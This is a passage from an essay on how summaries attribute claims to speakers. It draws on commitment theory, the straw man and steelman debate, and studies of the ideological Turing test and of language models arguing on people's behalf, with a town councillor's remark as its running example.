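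On this view, a summary should attribute an entailment to a speaker only if it was part of her point. Meibauer borrows an example from the linguist Robyn Carston in which Adam asks whether John drinks slivovitz and Bob replies that John doesn't drink any alcohol. Bob's words entail that John doesn't drink slivovitz, and he also meant to convey it, so a summary can attribute it to him. Sentence 2 would report the councillor's answer well enough if someone had asked her whether the pool cost more than £300,000, but nobody did. Nobody had asked about earlier leaks either, so sentence 3 also fails.

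Elder's account of the gym remark helps with sentence 5. To get from gym membership to losing weight, Alison has to assume that members go to the gym and exercise there, and that exercise tends to reduce weight. Linguists call these assumptions implicated premises. Hearers need them to work out the message, but they aren't part of it. The linguist Mira Ariel says they must be "seen but not heard". If the councillor was complaining, her listeners had to assume that the council could have moved the pool money, but she wasn't telling them so.

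Sentence 6 fails because the remark makes sense without it and her listeners would need the council's accounts to infer it. But if the treasurer had announced just before her remark that only closing the pool could pay for the roof, her colleagues might reasonably take her to be proposing closure. A summarizer who missed the announcement would not recognize the proposal.

Sentence 7 resembles what Elder calls a background assumption. Alison may suspect that the executive mentioned the gym because she is a woman, but she doesn't need that thought to work out that he wants her to lose weight. Similarly, a swimmer might hear indifference in the councillor's remark, but people can understand her complaint without supposing that she is indifferent. Elder notes that people can hold a speaker accountable for causing offence without claiming that she intended any. If the swimmer objects at the meeting,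 the summary can attribute the objection to him.

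## The view that speakers answer for what their claims imply and assume

Suppose the councillor says that she will cut the council tax and keep every library open, but the accounts show that the council can't afford both. She didn't say or mean to convey that her promises conflict, so a summary of what she said or meant will list only the two promises. But the treasurer can fairly ask how she plans to pay, and it isn't enough for her to reply that she hadn't thought about it. Many theorists of argument therefore hold that speakers answer for what their claims imply and what their arguments depend on, whether or not they had thought of it.

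Ordinary argument depends on holding speakers to what their claims imply and assume. Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, quotes John Locke's description of one common move, "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The move would never work if people answered only for the propositions they had in mind. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, accordingly treats commitment as something others infer from what a person says and does in a dialogue, rather than as a state of mind. This approach is attractive for summaries because the summarizer can work from the words on record without guessing what the speaker privately intended.

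Courts sometimes also hold speakers to what their claims imply. Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Establishing Commitments Between Ambiguity and Misquotation*, discuss a commercial for NicoDerm, a nicotine patch that smokers could wear for either 16 or 24 hours, while the rival Nicotrol patch allowed only 16. The commercial claimed that "more doctors prefer the patch that gives you the choice". The distributor had studies showing that doctors preferred NicoDerm, and one showing that they preferred a patch with both options, but none on whether they preferred NicoDerm *because* of the options. The court held the company to that causal claim without needing to find out what the copywriters had intended, reasoning that consumers would "necessarily and unavoidably" take the commercial that way.

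### Commitment stores, concessions and retraction

In *Fallacies* (1970), Hamblin proposed to explain fallacies as breaches of the rules of a dialogue. According to notes on the book from McMaster University, some of his rules fix what a participant may say at each point, and others update each speaker's commitment store, which can be a sheet of paper or a database, after every turn. When the councillor asserts that the roof leaks, that proposition goes into her store. Walton adds that if she gives an unqualified yes to a question, its presupposition goes in too. So a plain "yes" to "Has the council stopped wasting money?" commits her to the claim that it used to waste money. She could have avoided this by objecting to the question.

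Speakers can also withdraw commitments. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, describes two of Hamblin's moves. A speaker can declare "no commitment" to a statement, and if her commitments include both a statement and its negation, the other party can demand that she resolve the conflict by withdrawing one. Krabbe illustrates this with a man who says that he never answers a question, confirms that this is his answer, and then retreats to "Well, sometimes" when the questioner points out that he has just answered one. A fair summary reports his final position. An assistant that reports every statement in a long transcript as a current view will attribute to people positions they have since given up.

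In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Krabbe added distinctions that Hamblin's store lacked. A speaker who asserts something takes on a burden of proof and must defend it if challenged. A speaker who merely concedes it only allows the other side to use it in an argument. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter claims that the fine skating weather will hold, Olga asks why, and Peter asks whether she agrees that the almanac is right. She says yes. Peter may now argue from the almanac, but if he asks Olga why she trusts it, he commits what Krabbe calls a subtle kind of straw man, because she granted the point without asserting it. A summary would make the same mistake if it said "Olga thinks the almanac is right" instead of "Olga granted that the almanac is right."

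The rules for retraction depend on the type of commitment. A speaker can withdraw some concessions freely. Others are presumptions, which she can withdraw only by giving a reason, and a few are so basic to the discussion that withdrawing them ends it. When she withdraws a premise, she also withdraws the other premises that supported the conclusion jointly with it. For example, Peter might cite an almanac, relying on John's account of what it says, and then drop the almanac and cite weather reports instead. If Olga then asks whether John is trustworthy, she is attacking an argument that Peter has abandoned.

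Under another rule, anyone who concedes all the premises of the other side's argument, including the implicit ones, must either concede the conclusion or take back a premise. This choice matters for what a summary may report.

### Hidden commitments

Everything so far is on the "light side" of the store, meaning the speaker took it on openly. Other people can only guess at her dark-side commitments from her background, her behaviour or what she has said elsewhere, and she may not be aware of them. Krabbe (1990), in *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies*, borrows Walton's example of George, a committed socialist who is fed up with postal strikes and argues that private enterprise should take over the Post Office. His friend Bob objects that socialists don't think private enterprise should run state functions. Their discussion may show that George's principles do conflict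 with his proposal, in which case he will have to modify one or the other. Walton regards this kind of self-discovery as a major benefit of critical discussion, even when nobody wins.

In Walton's formal games, the dark side is a definite list of propositions. If a player denies a commitment on her list, a rule moves it into the open, where her opponent can use it. Real people have no such list. Walton suggests that the other party test a guess by asking, "Are you committed to this or not?" Bob can ask George, but someone summarizing George's letter to a newspaper usually can't.

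The summarizer is then likely to rely on George's label, which is risky. In one version of the example George is a communist, and Walton points out that he might hold a mild form of communism that leaves plenty of room for private firms. Walton also quotes the logician Augustus De Morgan, who complained in 1847 that critics take one premise from some members of a party and another from the rest, then attribute the conclusion to the whole party. Suppose half the residents at a meeting think the council should never borrow, and the other half think it must rebuild the school this year. Together the two claims may imply that the council should sell the pool, but it may be that nobody in the room thinks so, since each half can reject the other's premise. An assistant that summarizes what "residents" think could easily attribute that conclusion to all of them.

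### Why speakers don't answer for every consequence

Let A be the set of statements a speaker has on record, and let Cn(A) be the set of all their logical consequences. A speaker who answers for what her claims imply might answer for all of Cn(A). If background facts count too, she might answer for Cn(A ∪ B), where B is the set of those facts. (A ∪ B contains everything in either set.)

Speakers are clearly committed to some consequences of their claims. In *Foundations of illocutionary logic*, Searle and Vanderveken consider a speaker who asserts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. She is committed to the assertion that Socrates is mortal, although she hasn't made it. They call this a weak illocutionary commitment, where "illocutionary" describes acts such as asserting, promising and ordering. The commitment is strong when a speaker can't perform one act without performing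 the other. For example, someone who reports that the roof leaks has thereby asserted that it leaks. A summarizer can write "she said" for a strong commitment but not for a weak one, because the speaker in the first example never said that Socrates is mortal.

But extending weak commitment to everything in Cn(A) leads to absurd results. People miss remote consequences. Gottlob Frege worked for years on a logical system for arithmetic, published in 1893 and 1903, without seeing the contradiction that Bertrand Russell found in it. And no rulebook could require speakers to notice such consequences. A statement *p* is in Cn(A) exactly when adding "not *p*" to A produces an inconsistency, so a general test for consequences would also be a general test for inconsistency. Krabbe points out that no mechanical test for consistency can exist for languages as rich as predicate logic, the standard logic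 of "all" and "some". He concludes that a ban on inconsistency can't be a rule of dialogue, except for restricted cases such as fully explicit contradictions.

This view is harder to defend when speakers contradict themselves. In an example from Krabbe, Sue accuses Bill of leaving a greasy spot on her book. He replies that he never borrowed it, that the spot was already there, and that he returned it spotless. If he returned it, he borrowed it, and in standard logic it follows that he borrowed it or the mayor is a spy. But he also says he didn't borrow it, so the mayor must be a spy. The same steps would commit Bill to any statement at all. Krabbe more sensibly judges Bill's defence weak but not worthless, since Bill might be able to substantiate one part of it, which would clear him. A good summary would report all three claims and mention that they can't all be true.

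Krabbe notes that minimal logic, a weaker system, lets someone hold both P and not-P without having to assert everything. This doesn't help Bill much, because a contradiction still implies the negation of every statement. He would be committed to denying that the mayor is a spy and also to denying that the mayor isn't one.

Adding background facts causes a further problem. Every member of B is in Cn(A ∪ B), so if B contains all the facts, the councillor is committed to the depth of the pool and the height of Everest. A single honest mistake would also commit her to everything, just as Bill was. For example, if builders mended the roof yesterday, B contains "the roof doesn't leak", which contradicts her statement. B therefore has to be much smaller, perhaps only the facts that she and her listeners accept, which may not include the council's accounts.

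A speaker might reject even an obvious consequence of what she said. If *p* follows from A, she can't consistently keep all of A and reject *p*, but logic doesn't determine whether she should accept *p* or give up part of A. Walton says that whether someone should be able to retract a claim on learning that it implies something she rejects depends on the rules of the dialogue. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules for discussion, she often can. So being committed to *p* usually means having to accept *p* or take back something she said. A summary that reports only *p* presents her as accepting it, when she may well prefer to take something back.

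A defender of the view can accept all this and settle for a modest version, on which speakers answer for short, obvious consequences of statements they still maintain, together with facts they accept. This is enough to hold the councillor to the conflict between her promises once the treasurer has shown her the accounts. (Automatic checks on summaries also test for "entailment", though in a looser sense than the logician's.)

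### Which missing premise?

Analysts add unexpressed premises to a speaker's argument rather than deriving them from what the speaker said. When the stated reasons, R, do not entail the conclusion, *c*, the analyst looks for a premise *u* such that *c* follows from R and *u* together. Logic hardly narrows the search, because even *c* itself or a contradiction would work. The weakest such premise is the "logical minimum", the conditional "if R, then *c*", because any premise that works implies it. Any stronger premise needs some other justification.

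Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the founders of pragma-dialectics, wrote a code for reasonable discussion that forbids speakers from denying premises they left implicit and forbids their opponents from falsely attributing implicit premises to them. Under this rule, the Swiss journalist who mocked Ashton Kutcher's marriage advice because Kutcher's wife had filed for divorce can't deny suggesting that a failed marriage was relevant, but a reader can't attribute to him the premise that divorced people are always wrong about love.

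To apply the rule, someone has to decide which premise the speaker left implicit. Oswald applies his test of most effect for least effort to the two Kutcher premises, that people with unsuccessful marriages make poor counsellors and that people with successful marriages make credible ones. The effects are about equal, since people who hear either premise tend to infer the other. (If someone offers you five dollars if you mow the lawn, you assume you won't get it otherwise.) The first premise takes less effort because the headline has already made the reader think of an unsuccessful marriage. Oswald therefore attributes the first premise to the journalist and concludes that he did not commit the fallacy.

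This method is more precise than an appeal to intuition, and an analyst who prefers another premise has something definite to dispute. But it only ranks candidates against each other, and the best of a poor list may not be good enough to attribute to anyone. Oswald also says that his comparison need not describe what went on in the journalist's mind, so it identifies a plausible commitment but doesn't show what the journalist believed.

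Walton also warns that an analyst can distort an everyday argument by supplying a strict "all" where the speaker relied on "generally", since most such arguments rest on generalizations with exceptions. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* (Walton and Macagno, 2019) takes an example from Lewiński and Oswald. Someone explains that a motion won a majority but failed for lack of a quorum, and a critic replies that he is sad to hear that majority rule no longer applies in Parliament. The critic has treated a rule with well-known exceptions as if it had none. An analyst can also err in the other direction, by picking whichever premise makes the argument best, which is a step towards steelmanning.

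### Walton and Macagno's test

Walton and Macagno set out the reasoning behind a contested attribution in two premises and a conclusion. The evidence shows that the speaker is committed to one proposition, and people committed to that proposition are generally committed to a second, so she is committed to the second. They attach two critical questions to this argument: what evidence is there for or against the first commitment, and might this case be an exception to the general link?

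They turn this into a nine-step procedure for deciding whether someone has attacked a straw man. Leaving out the parts that concern only the attack, it comes to this:

1. State exactly what the report attributes to the speaker.
2. Decide whether it is supposed to be her conclusion, one of her premises or the link between them.
3. Find the passage it rests on. If nobody can find one, the burden of producing it lies with whoever made the attribution.
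4. Try to derive the attributed proposition from the passage.
5. If the derivation fails, reject the attribution. If it succeeds, accept it until someone offers a better reading of the text.

Placing the burden on the reporter seems right, because readers seldom check, and someone who asks for a summary has already decided not to read the whole thing. Oswald and Lewiński, in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, cite Sally Jackson's observation that people stop examining an argument once careful thought takes more effort than they think the issue is worth.

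The fourth step is the hard one. Walton and Macagno follow the linguist Jacques Moeschler in ranking commitments by type of content. Entailments and presuppositions commit a speaker most strongly, followed by explicatures (what her words state once context has filled them in) and then implicatures. They add that context can change this order. If a woman tells her husband "Buy me a necklace", she is strongly committed to the request. If she says "There is a nice necklace in the shop", the request is weaker, and if she only remarks that a necklace is made of gold, she may not be requesting anything. A commitment is strong when the inference is immediate and clearly relevant to the conversation, and weak when listeners could draw the inference but have no particular reason to.

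Where an utterance has several possible readings, Walton and Macagno choose between them by inference to the best explanation. The best reading is the one that explains the utterance satisfactorily and better than its rivals do. Macagno and Walton use *California v. Brown* (1987) to show how context can decide between readings. A judge had told jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy" and so on. The defendant argued that "mere" applied only to "sentiment", so the judge had told jurors to ignore sympathy altogether. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that on this reading three days of favourable testimony would have been "a virtual charade".

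Al Gore's remark about the internet is less clear-cut. In a 1999 interview, Wolf Blitzer asked what distinguished him from his rival for the presidential nomination, and Gore said that in Congress he "took the initiative in creating the Internet". Reporters and comedians turned this into a claim to have invented it. Nobody infers from "Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb" that he built one, but it's natural to infer from "Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening the court of arbitration at The Hague" that he opened it. Walton and Macagno decide the case by the rest of Gore's answer, which listed things he had done as a legislator. They allow that the remark may be ambiguous, but then anyone who drops "took the initiative in" needs to show why the more boastful reading is better, and nothing in the interview favors that reading.

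The procedure is harder to apply to summaries of long works. In 1961 the historian A. J. P. Taylor answered a savage review by Hugh Trevor-Roper with a two-column table that set eleven of the reviewer's statements about his book beside passages from the book itself. In one row, Trevor-Roper reported Taylor as claiming that Western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's demands, but the passage beside it contained no such claim. Trevor-Roper protested that he was summarizing a thesis drawn from many passages, which he couldn't match to single quotations. Walton and Macagno think he had a point, though his reply made a poor impression. A summarizer in his position can still list the passages he combined, so that other people can check whether together they support the thesis.

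### Sentences 5 and 6

On this view, the councillor answers for sentence 2, because her figure entails it, and for sentence 3, because her word "still" presupposes it. She doesn't answer for sentence 7, since nothing she said implies it and none of her arguments depends on it. The other inferred commitments take more work to judge by this method.

Sentence 5, "She assumes the council may move pool money to schools", attributes a premise to her. The only evidence for it is her remark about the roof and the pool, which supports the premise only if she meant it as the complaint in sentence 4. The two milder readings explain the remark about as well. One of Walton and Macagno's critical questions is whether it would be better to keep investigating than to draw a conclusion yet. Here it would be, so the present evidence doesn't justify sentence 5.

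Now suppose she had added, "That money should have gone to the school." She would then have stated her argument, and if the treasurer said that the pool money came from a grant for sports facilities, she couldn't reply that she never claimed otherwise. She would have to dispute the terms of the grant or withdraw her complaint. Even so, her argument requires only that the council could have spent last year's £400,000 on the roof, while sentence 5 attributes to her the broader claim that the council has a general power to move pool money to schools. A summary should say no more than "Her argument requires that the council was free to spend the £400,000 on the roof."

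Sentence 6, "She is committed to closing the pool", fails even if B includes the accounts. As before, they show only that she faces a choice. A summarizer might appeal to the principle that people who want a result are committed to whatever it takes, but that principle has many exceptions. People often give up goals when they learn what those goals require. If the treasurer showed her the figures, the summarizer should report her reply.

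The wording of sentence 6 is a separate problem, because most people who read "she is committed to" in a summary will think she has made up her mind.

Anyone who holds this view therefore has to distinguish "her claim implies *p*" from "she believes *p*". The implication is a relation between propositions, so anyone with the text and the relevant facts can try to check it, even if she has never thought about *p*, but whether she believes *p* is a fact about her that logic can't establish. Frege's axioms, for example, implied a contradiction that he didn't believe. If George's socialism really does conflict with his proposal, an AI system summarizing his views can write that his principles imply that the state should keep the Post Office. It can't write that George believes it should, when he has just been arguing for the opposite.

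## Strengthening a view versus stating it as its holders would

A summarizer can also misattribute by being generous. People often argue badly, especially aloud, and the councillor's remark about the roof and the pool is barely an argument. A helpful assistant might work out the best case she could have made, a steelman, and report it as hers. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) mentions several respectable motives for steelmanning. We are more likely to reach the truth if we face the strongest opponent, even one we have to construct. Generous interpretation can also help underrepresented groups get a hearing, and a teacher who improves a student's clumsy point shows him how to make it better next time. A resident deciding what the council should do about the roof might well get more from a good argument than from a faithful record of a weak one.

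Someone who strengthens another person's argument relies on their own idea of a good reason, which the other person may not share. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an ancient Roman who travels to the present and reads a progressive's case for higher unemployment benefits. Following a blog it cites, the post assumes that Rome's dole had nothing to do with equality or concern for the poor, but made the emperor popular, displayed Rome's wealth and honoured Annona, a goddess who personified the dole. The article baffles the Roman until he tries to read it charitably. He then decides that higher benefits would demonstrate America's power and please Annona, and wonders why the writer didn't say so. A modern reader who credited the emperors with egalitarian reasons for the dole would make the same mistake.

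The Roman now thinks better of the policy, but he has learned nothing about the progressive, who has never heard of Annona. In the comments, the post's author also worries that, because many intelligent people favour higher benefits for the sake of equality, the Roman may treat their support as evidence for the argument about Annona, which only he has ever made. Summaries can mislead in the same way. Suppose forty residents sign a letter asking for a new roof, and an assistant reports that they "argue" from the rising cost of repairs. Readers will think forty people found this argument convincing, when the assistant may have come up with it.

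Strengthening one speaker's view can also misrepresent another speaker. In a 2012 television interview, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to raising taxes fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised them. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever done so. A blogger defended him by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70 to 28 per cent under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The claim about the top rate was easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it and Stahl hadn't challenged it. Aikin and Casey call such a distortion an "iron man" and observe that it makes the critic's accurate objection look like a blunder. Similarly, if the summarizer strengthens the councillor's remark into a general case for putting repairs first, the treasurer's reply that the pool money came from a sports grant will look like a quibble.

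### The dispute over steelmanning

Critics of steelmanning usually recommend the ideological Turing test, in which you try to pass for someone who holds the view. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011, by analogy with Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human (EA Forum, *Ideological Turing test*). Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that trying to pass this test should be a normal part of most arguments, whereas steelmanning is useful only occasionally. He doesn't care whether you can imitate your opponents' jargon, as long as you can correctly describe what they believe and why. What a person believes is a factual question, but he thinks steelmanners treat it as a matter of being fair to each side. If they replace a mistaken belief with a better one, they make the mistake harder to notice and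 the person's behaviour harder to understand.

Bensinger quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that steelmanning "is not a tool of understanding and communication". Yudkowsky allows that it can help someone who has met only a garbled popular version of an idea and wonders what an intelligent person might mean by it. In a conversation with someone you respect, he recommends offering a steelman mainly to reveal your own assumptions. He also thinks the steelman is usually weaker than the original argument, which is plausible when the person revising it lacks the background that made the original work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complains that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

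Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he is usually more interested in the world than in other people's models of it. He couldn't pass for a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and he thinks this is basically fine, because he has strong reasons to doubt both and too little time to study the case for them. He doesn't want critics to have to pass for him before they criticize his ideas, since he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. When a criticism is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he prefers to repair it and learn from it. Programmers do this constantly when they accept a colleague's suggested code change with changes of their own. Davis grants that the ideological Turing test is a good remedy when someone keeps misrepresenting you, or when a would-be steelmanner is making your arguments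 worse.

Addison (2023), in *in favor of steelmanning*, gives a more everyday example. You are feeling sad, and a friend tells you to get a dog. You don't much like dogs, so hearing how joyful they are doesn't persuade you. But the friend also mentions that a dog lying beside you makes the house feel less empty, and you realize that you should get a cat. That isn't an accurate account of the friend's advice, but Addison accepts this, taking the "strongest" version of an argument to be the one that seems strongest to the person constructing it. Addison compares a steelman to fan fiction about someone's idea, and advises people who pass one on to make clear that it is their own spin.

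The two camps differ on what the reader wants to know. Davis and Addison mostly want to know what is true or what to do, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who thought of an argument. Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky want to find out what somebody thinks, and even a good argument is the wrong answer to that question if the person doesn't hold it. They still disagree about which situation is more common, but a summarizer doesn't need to settle that, because anyone who writes "she argues" is making a claim about a person. Davis's programmer may rewrite a colleague's suggestion as he likes, but he would mislead the rest of the team if he logged the rewritten version under the colleague's name.

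A user who asks an assistant for the best case for mending the roof wants the strongest argument, as Davis does, while one who asks what the councillor thinks wants the view as the councillor would state it, as Bensinger does. "Summarize the argument for the roof" could mean either, so the assistant may have to ask.

A summarizer can still exercise ordinary charity. If the councillor says "the school pool still leaks" and plainly means the roof, the summarizer should correct the slip. A commenter on *Dangers of steelmanning* suggests distinguishing such a correction from a steelman by asking whether the speaker would agree that this is what she really meant to say. The councillor would welcome the correction, but the progressive would reject the argument about Annona.

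### Endorsement as a standard of accuracy

The commenter's question can serve as a general standard, by which a summary states someone's view accurately if she would accept it as hers. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, recommends that before critics attack a position, they restate it so clearly and fairly that its holder would find no fault with the restatement. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, notes that people sometimes confuse this with steelmanning, though Dennett's rule doesn't require critics to improve the argument.

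In three experiments with 200 people each, Younis tested whether such fairness makes criticism less effective. Participants read exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case faithfully, distorted it or skipped the restatement, and then gave the same argument for the other charity. Compared with faithful restatement, distortion lowered ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness by 0.39 points and of the reply's reasonableness by 0.74, both on seven-point scales. Faithful restatement was not rated significantly better than no restatement, and the three versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. So fairness did not make the reply less effective here, although these readers, unlike many readers of a summary, had the original argument in front of them.

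Researchers have also asked how well people can state views they oppose. In a 1972 study that Econlib describes, Dawes, Singer and Lemons recruited students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War. The students wrote some statements they thought a typical hawk would endorse and others they thought a typical dove would endorse. A second group of hawks and doves then agreed or disagreed with the statements meant for their own side. Both hawks and doves rejected more of the statements written by their opponents than of those written by their own side.

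Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, ran an imitation game with incentives about the US health care debate. Partisans on both sides described the most common arguments for and against Obamacare, and he used language-processing algorithms to compare the imitations with the genuine arguments. The partisans had limited ability to simulate their opponents' perspective. Those who were more politically sophisticated described their own side better, but not the other side. The imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments, so people can apparently misrepresent their opponents by making them sound too moderate. A reader looking for straw men could easily miss this.

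Two later studies are more encouraging. In *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 1,200 people from opposite sides of three contested topics in Britain. Participants gave reasons for and against their own position, and people on the opposing side rated the reasons. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed with arguments from their own side. Pass rates ranged from 54 to 71 per cent, according to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a study with 1,648 participants, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols asked Democrats and Republicans to write 100-word statements beginning "I'm a Democrat because..." or "I'm a Republican because...", regardless of their own party. Both sides produced convincing impressions of the other.

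These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different standards. Yeomans asked whether imitations resembled the arguments partisans make. Brand and colleagues asked whether holders of a view agreed with the imitations, and Mastroianni and colleagues asked whether anyone could tell them from genuine arguments. A vegan may agree with a sound argument about land use that had nothing to do with why she gave up meat. The partisans in Yeomans's study also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations, so an imitation can go unnoticed and still be unrepresentative. Resemblance to what people actually say is the closest of the three standards to what a summary needs.

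Exposure to a view doesn't guarantee that someone can state it, either. PsyPost's *can you think like your political opponent* reports that in Brand and colleagues' study, people who said they often discussed the topic with opponents were no more likely to pass. On veganism, those who had spent the most time researching it did worse on some measures. We should therefore be wary of assuming that a language model can speak for vegans because it has read a lot about veganism. The ability to state an opposing view may also be separate from what helps people get along. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 participants defend their own or the opposite side in a debate or in writing. Product on Purpose reports that writing for the opposite side brought the largest immediate drop in animosity, about 0.45 standard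 deviations, but that the effect faded within weeks. The experiment was about hostility, so it doesn't show whether participants described their opponents accurately.

All these studies concern groups, but a summary usually attributes a view to one person, so the relevant test is whether that person would endorse it. A statement that most hawks would endorse may still misreport a particular hawk, who might oppose withdrawal for reasons of his own.

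Even the councillor's own endorsement of a summary can mislead. Stevens (2021) argues in *Fooling the Victim* that people sometimes fall for a straw man of their own view. They are vulnerable if they never fully worked out their reasons and can state them only vaguely, or if they have forgotten part of the reasoning that first persuaded them. A flattering version is probably even easier to accept. If an assistant shows the councillor an elegant argument about maintenance costs and asks whether that is what she meant, she has a strong incentive to say yes. She might also disown an accurate report of something she regrets saying. Asking speakers to check summaries is still a useful way to audit them, but their answers should be treated as evidence alongside the transcript. Even if she adopts the better argument today, a summary of last week's meeting shouldn't say that she made it there.

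### What models supply when they argue for someone

Strengthening a view is riskier when language models do it if they tend to add the reasons they favour themselves. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people with essays by five models from different companies. People wrote 1,039 contributions to 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 contributions to 61 *Boston Review* forums, and the models wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments, and judged which of them substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs of main arguments, its judgements matched those of each of two human annotators 93 per cent of the time.

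When the models saw only the question, they kept giving the same answer. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3 per cent of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models said roughly that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop chasing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar, while others wrote about the futility of trying to control suburban life, or about purification rituals as a search for the sacred. The models were also milder in debates with two clear sides, where 63.4 per cent of their essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 per cent of the human essays. Yeomans's partisans erred in the same direction, though he measured it differently.

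Kim and colleagues then asked the models for essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model recovered only about half of the distinct main arguments people had made. Depending on the model, roughly 40 to 52 per cent of its main arguments matched nothing the human writers in the debate had said. Each debate had only five or so writers, so other people may well hold those views, but they would be poor guesses at what these writers thought.

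In a third condition, the one closest to steelmanning a named person, the researchers gave a model one writer's main argument, an anonymized biography and a description of the writer's tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. The model therefore started with the conclusion and had to supply the reasons. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0 per cent of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with an average of 18.4 per cent when the same model wrote on behalf of different people. The models tended to offer general, hedged considerations where people cited a particular hurricane or kind of bicycle lane. If the councillor's own reason is that rain came through the ceiling during her daughter's exam, a model that fills in her reasons will probably miss it and give a general argument about infrastructure instead.

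These numbers measure variety and don't show that any given attribution was wrong. The models also wrote without seeing the human essays, whereas a summarizer has its source and should do better when it sticks to it. Kim and colleagues did not test endorsement directly, which would have meant showing each writer the essay composed from her perspective and asking whether she would sign it. They compared 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model had made the same main argument. Two reward models, systems trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the model's essay higher in every debate. A developer who uses such a system's scores to choose between statements of a view may therefore move further from how its holders put it.

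### Three reports of the councillor

| Version | Report |
|---|---|
| Straw man | She thinks the council shouldn't pay for a pool while any public building needs repairs. |
| Steelman | She argues that the roof should have come first, because a leak costs more to fix every year and a pool can wait. |
| Statement she would probably endorse | She pressed the council to mend the school roof, contrasting the leak with the £400,000 it spent on the pool last year. |

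The straw man turns a remark about one roof into a rule that would close many of the country's leisure centres, and somebody will probably object to it. People are less likely to object to the steelman, because it is reasonable and makes the councillor look good. But she didn't say that leaks get more expensive or that the pool could wait, and she may disagree with both claims. She may even have voted for the new pool because the old one was unsafe. Another councillor who wants the roof mended might endorse the steelman, so it could pass an ideological Turing test among people on her side and still misreport what she argued. She could accept the last version whichever of the three readings of her remark is right.

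An assistant that thinks the point about rising costs is worth making can write "A stronger argument for her view is that leaks get more expensive every year." This is much better than "She argues that leaks get more expensive every year" because it doesn't attribute the argument to her. But it still attributes a view to her without saying which one. If the previous sentence was about the pool, "her view" will seem to mean that the pool was a mistake. "A stronger argument for mending the roof now" avoids the problem by naming the conclusion. "Stronger" is the assistant's own judgement, so if the assistant has no grounds for the comparison, it can write "another argument" instead.

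Connecting words can undo this care. In "She wants the roof mended, because leaks get more expensive every year," the word "because" attributes the reason to her again. Splitting the sentence in two doesn't fully solve the problem, because readers often take the second sentence as a continuation of what she said. If there is any doubt, the assistant should add that she did not make this argument herself.

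## Stating the implication separately, as the summarizer's own inference

An assistant that offers "another argument for mending the roof" has stopped speaking for the councillor and started speaking for itself. The sixth view applies this to every kind of addition. A summary puts the speaker's name on what she said, and gives any implication worth mentioning as a labelled inference, next to the words it rests on. For example:

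> She said the school roof still leaks and that the council spent £400,000 on the pool last year. The comparison suggests that the money could have gone to the roof, though she did not say so.

A reader learns about the probable complaint, and can reject the summarizer's inference without losing the facts behind it.

### The seven sentences rewritten

| No. | Rewritten sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
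| 1 | She said the school roof still leaks. | Acceptable as it stands |
| 2 | She put last year's spending on the pool at £400,000. | No inference needed |
| 3 | Her word "still" implies that the roof leaked before. | Acceptable if earlier leaks matter |
| 4 | She did not say so, but the comparison suggests that the money could have gone to the roof. | Acceptable with the label |
| 5 | If she was arguing that the £400,000 should have gone to the roof, her argument requires that the council was free to spend it there. | Needs a visible premise |
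| 6 | If the council cannot fund both, mending the roof this year would mean closing the pool. | Needs a visible premise |
| 7 | (none) | Leave out |

Sentence 5 depends on a reading of the councillor's remark, and sentence 6 depends on a fact about the council's money. The original wording hid both conditions. Stating them lets the treasurer dispute either one without disputing anything the councillor said. If the summarizer has the accounts, it should cite them.

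Labelling sentence 7 as an inference doesn't fix it. "Her remark may suggest that she cares little about swimmers" is still a claim about evidence, and it is wrong. A remark E is evidence for a hypothesis H only if people are more likely to make the remark when H is true than when it is false, or P(E | H) > P(E | not H). Suppose that 30 per cent of councillors think the pool money went to the wrong place, and that they are four times as likely as the others to make this remark. The remark then raises the probability that this councillor thinks so from 30 to about 63 per cent, which seems enough for a labelled inference but not for "she thinks". Now suppose that 5 per cent of councillors care little about swimmers, and that they are only 1.2 times as likely as the others to make the remark. The probability rises from 5 to about 6 per cent, which is too small a change to be worth reporting.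 A summarizer won't have these numbers, but it can consider whether a keen swimmer might just as easily have made the remark.

### Wording that keeps the two apart

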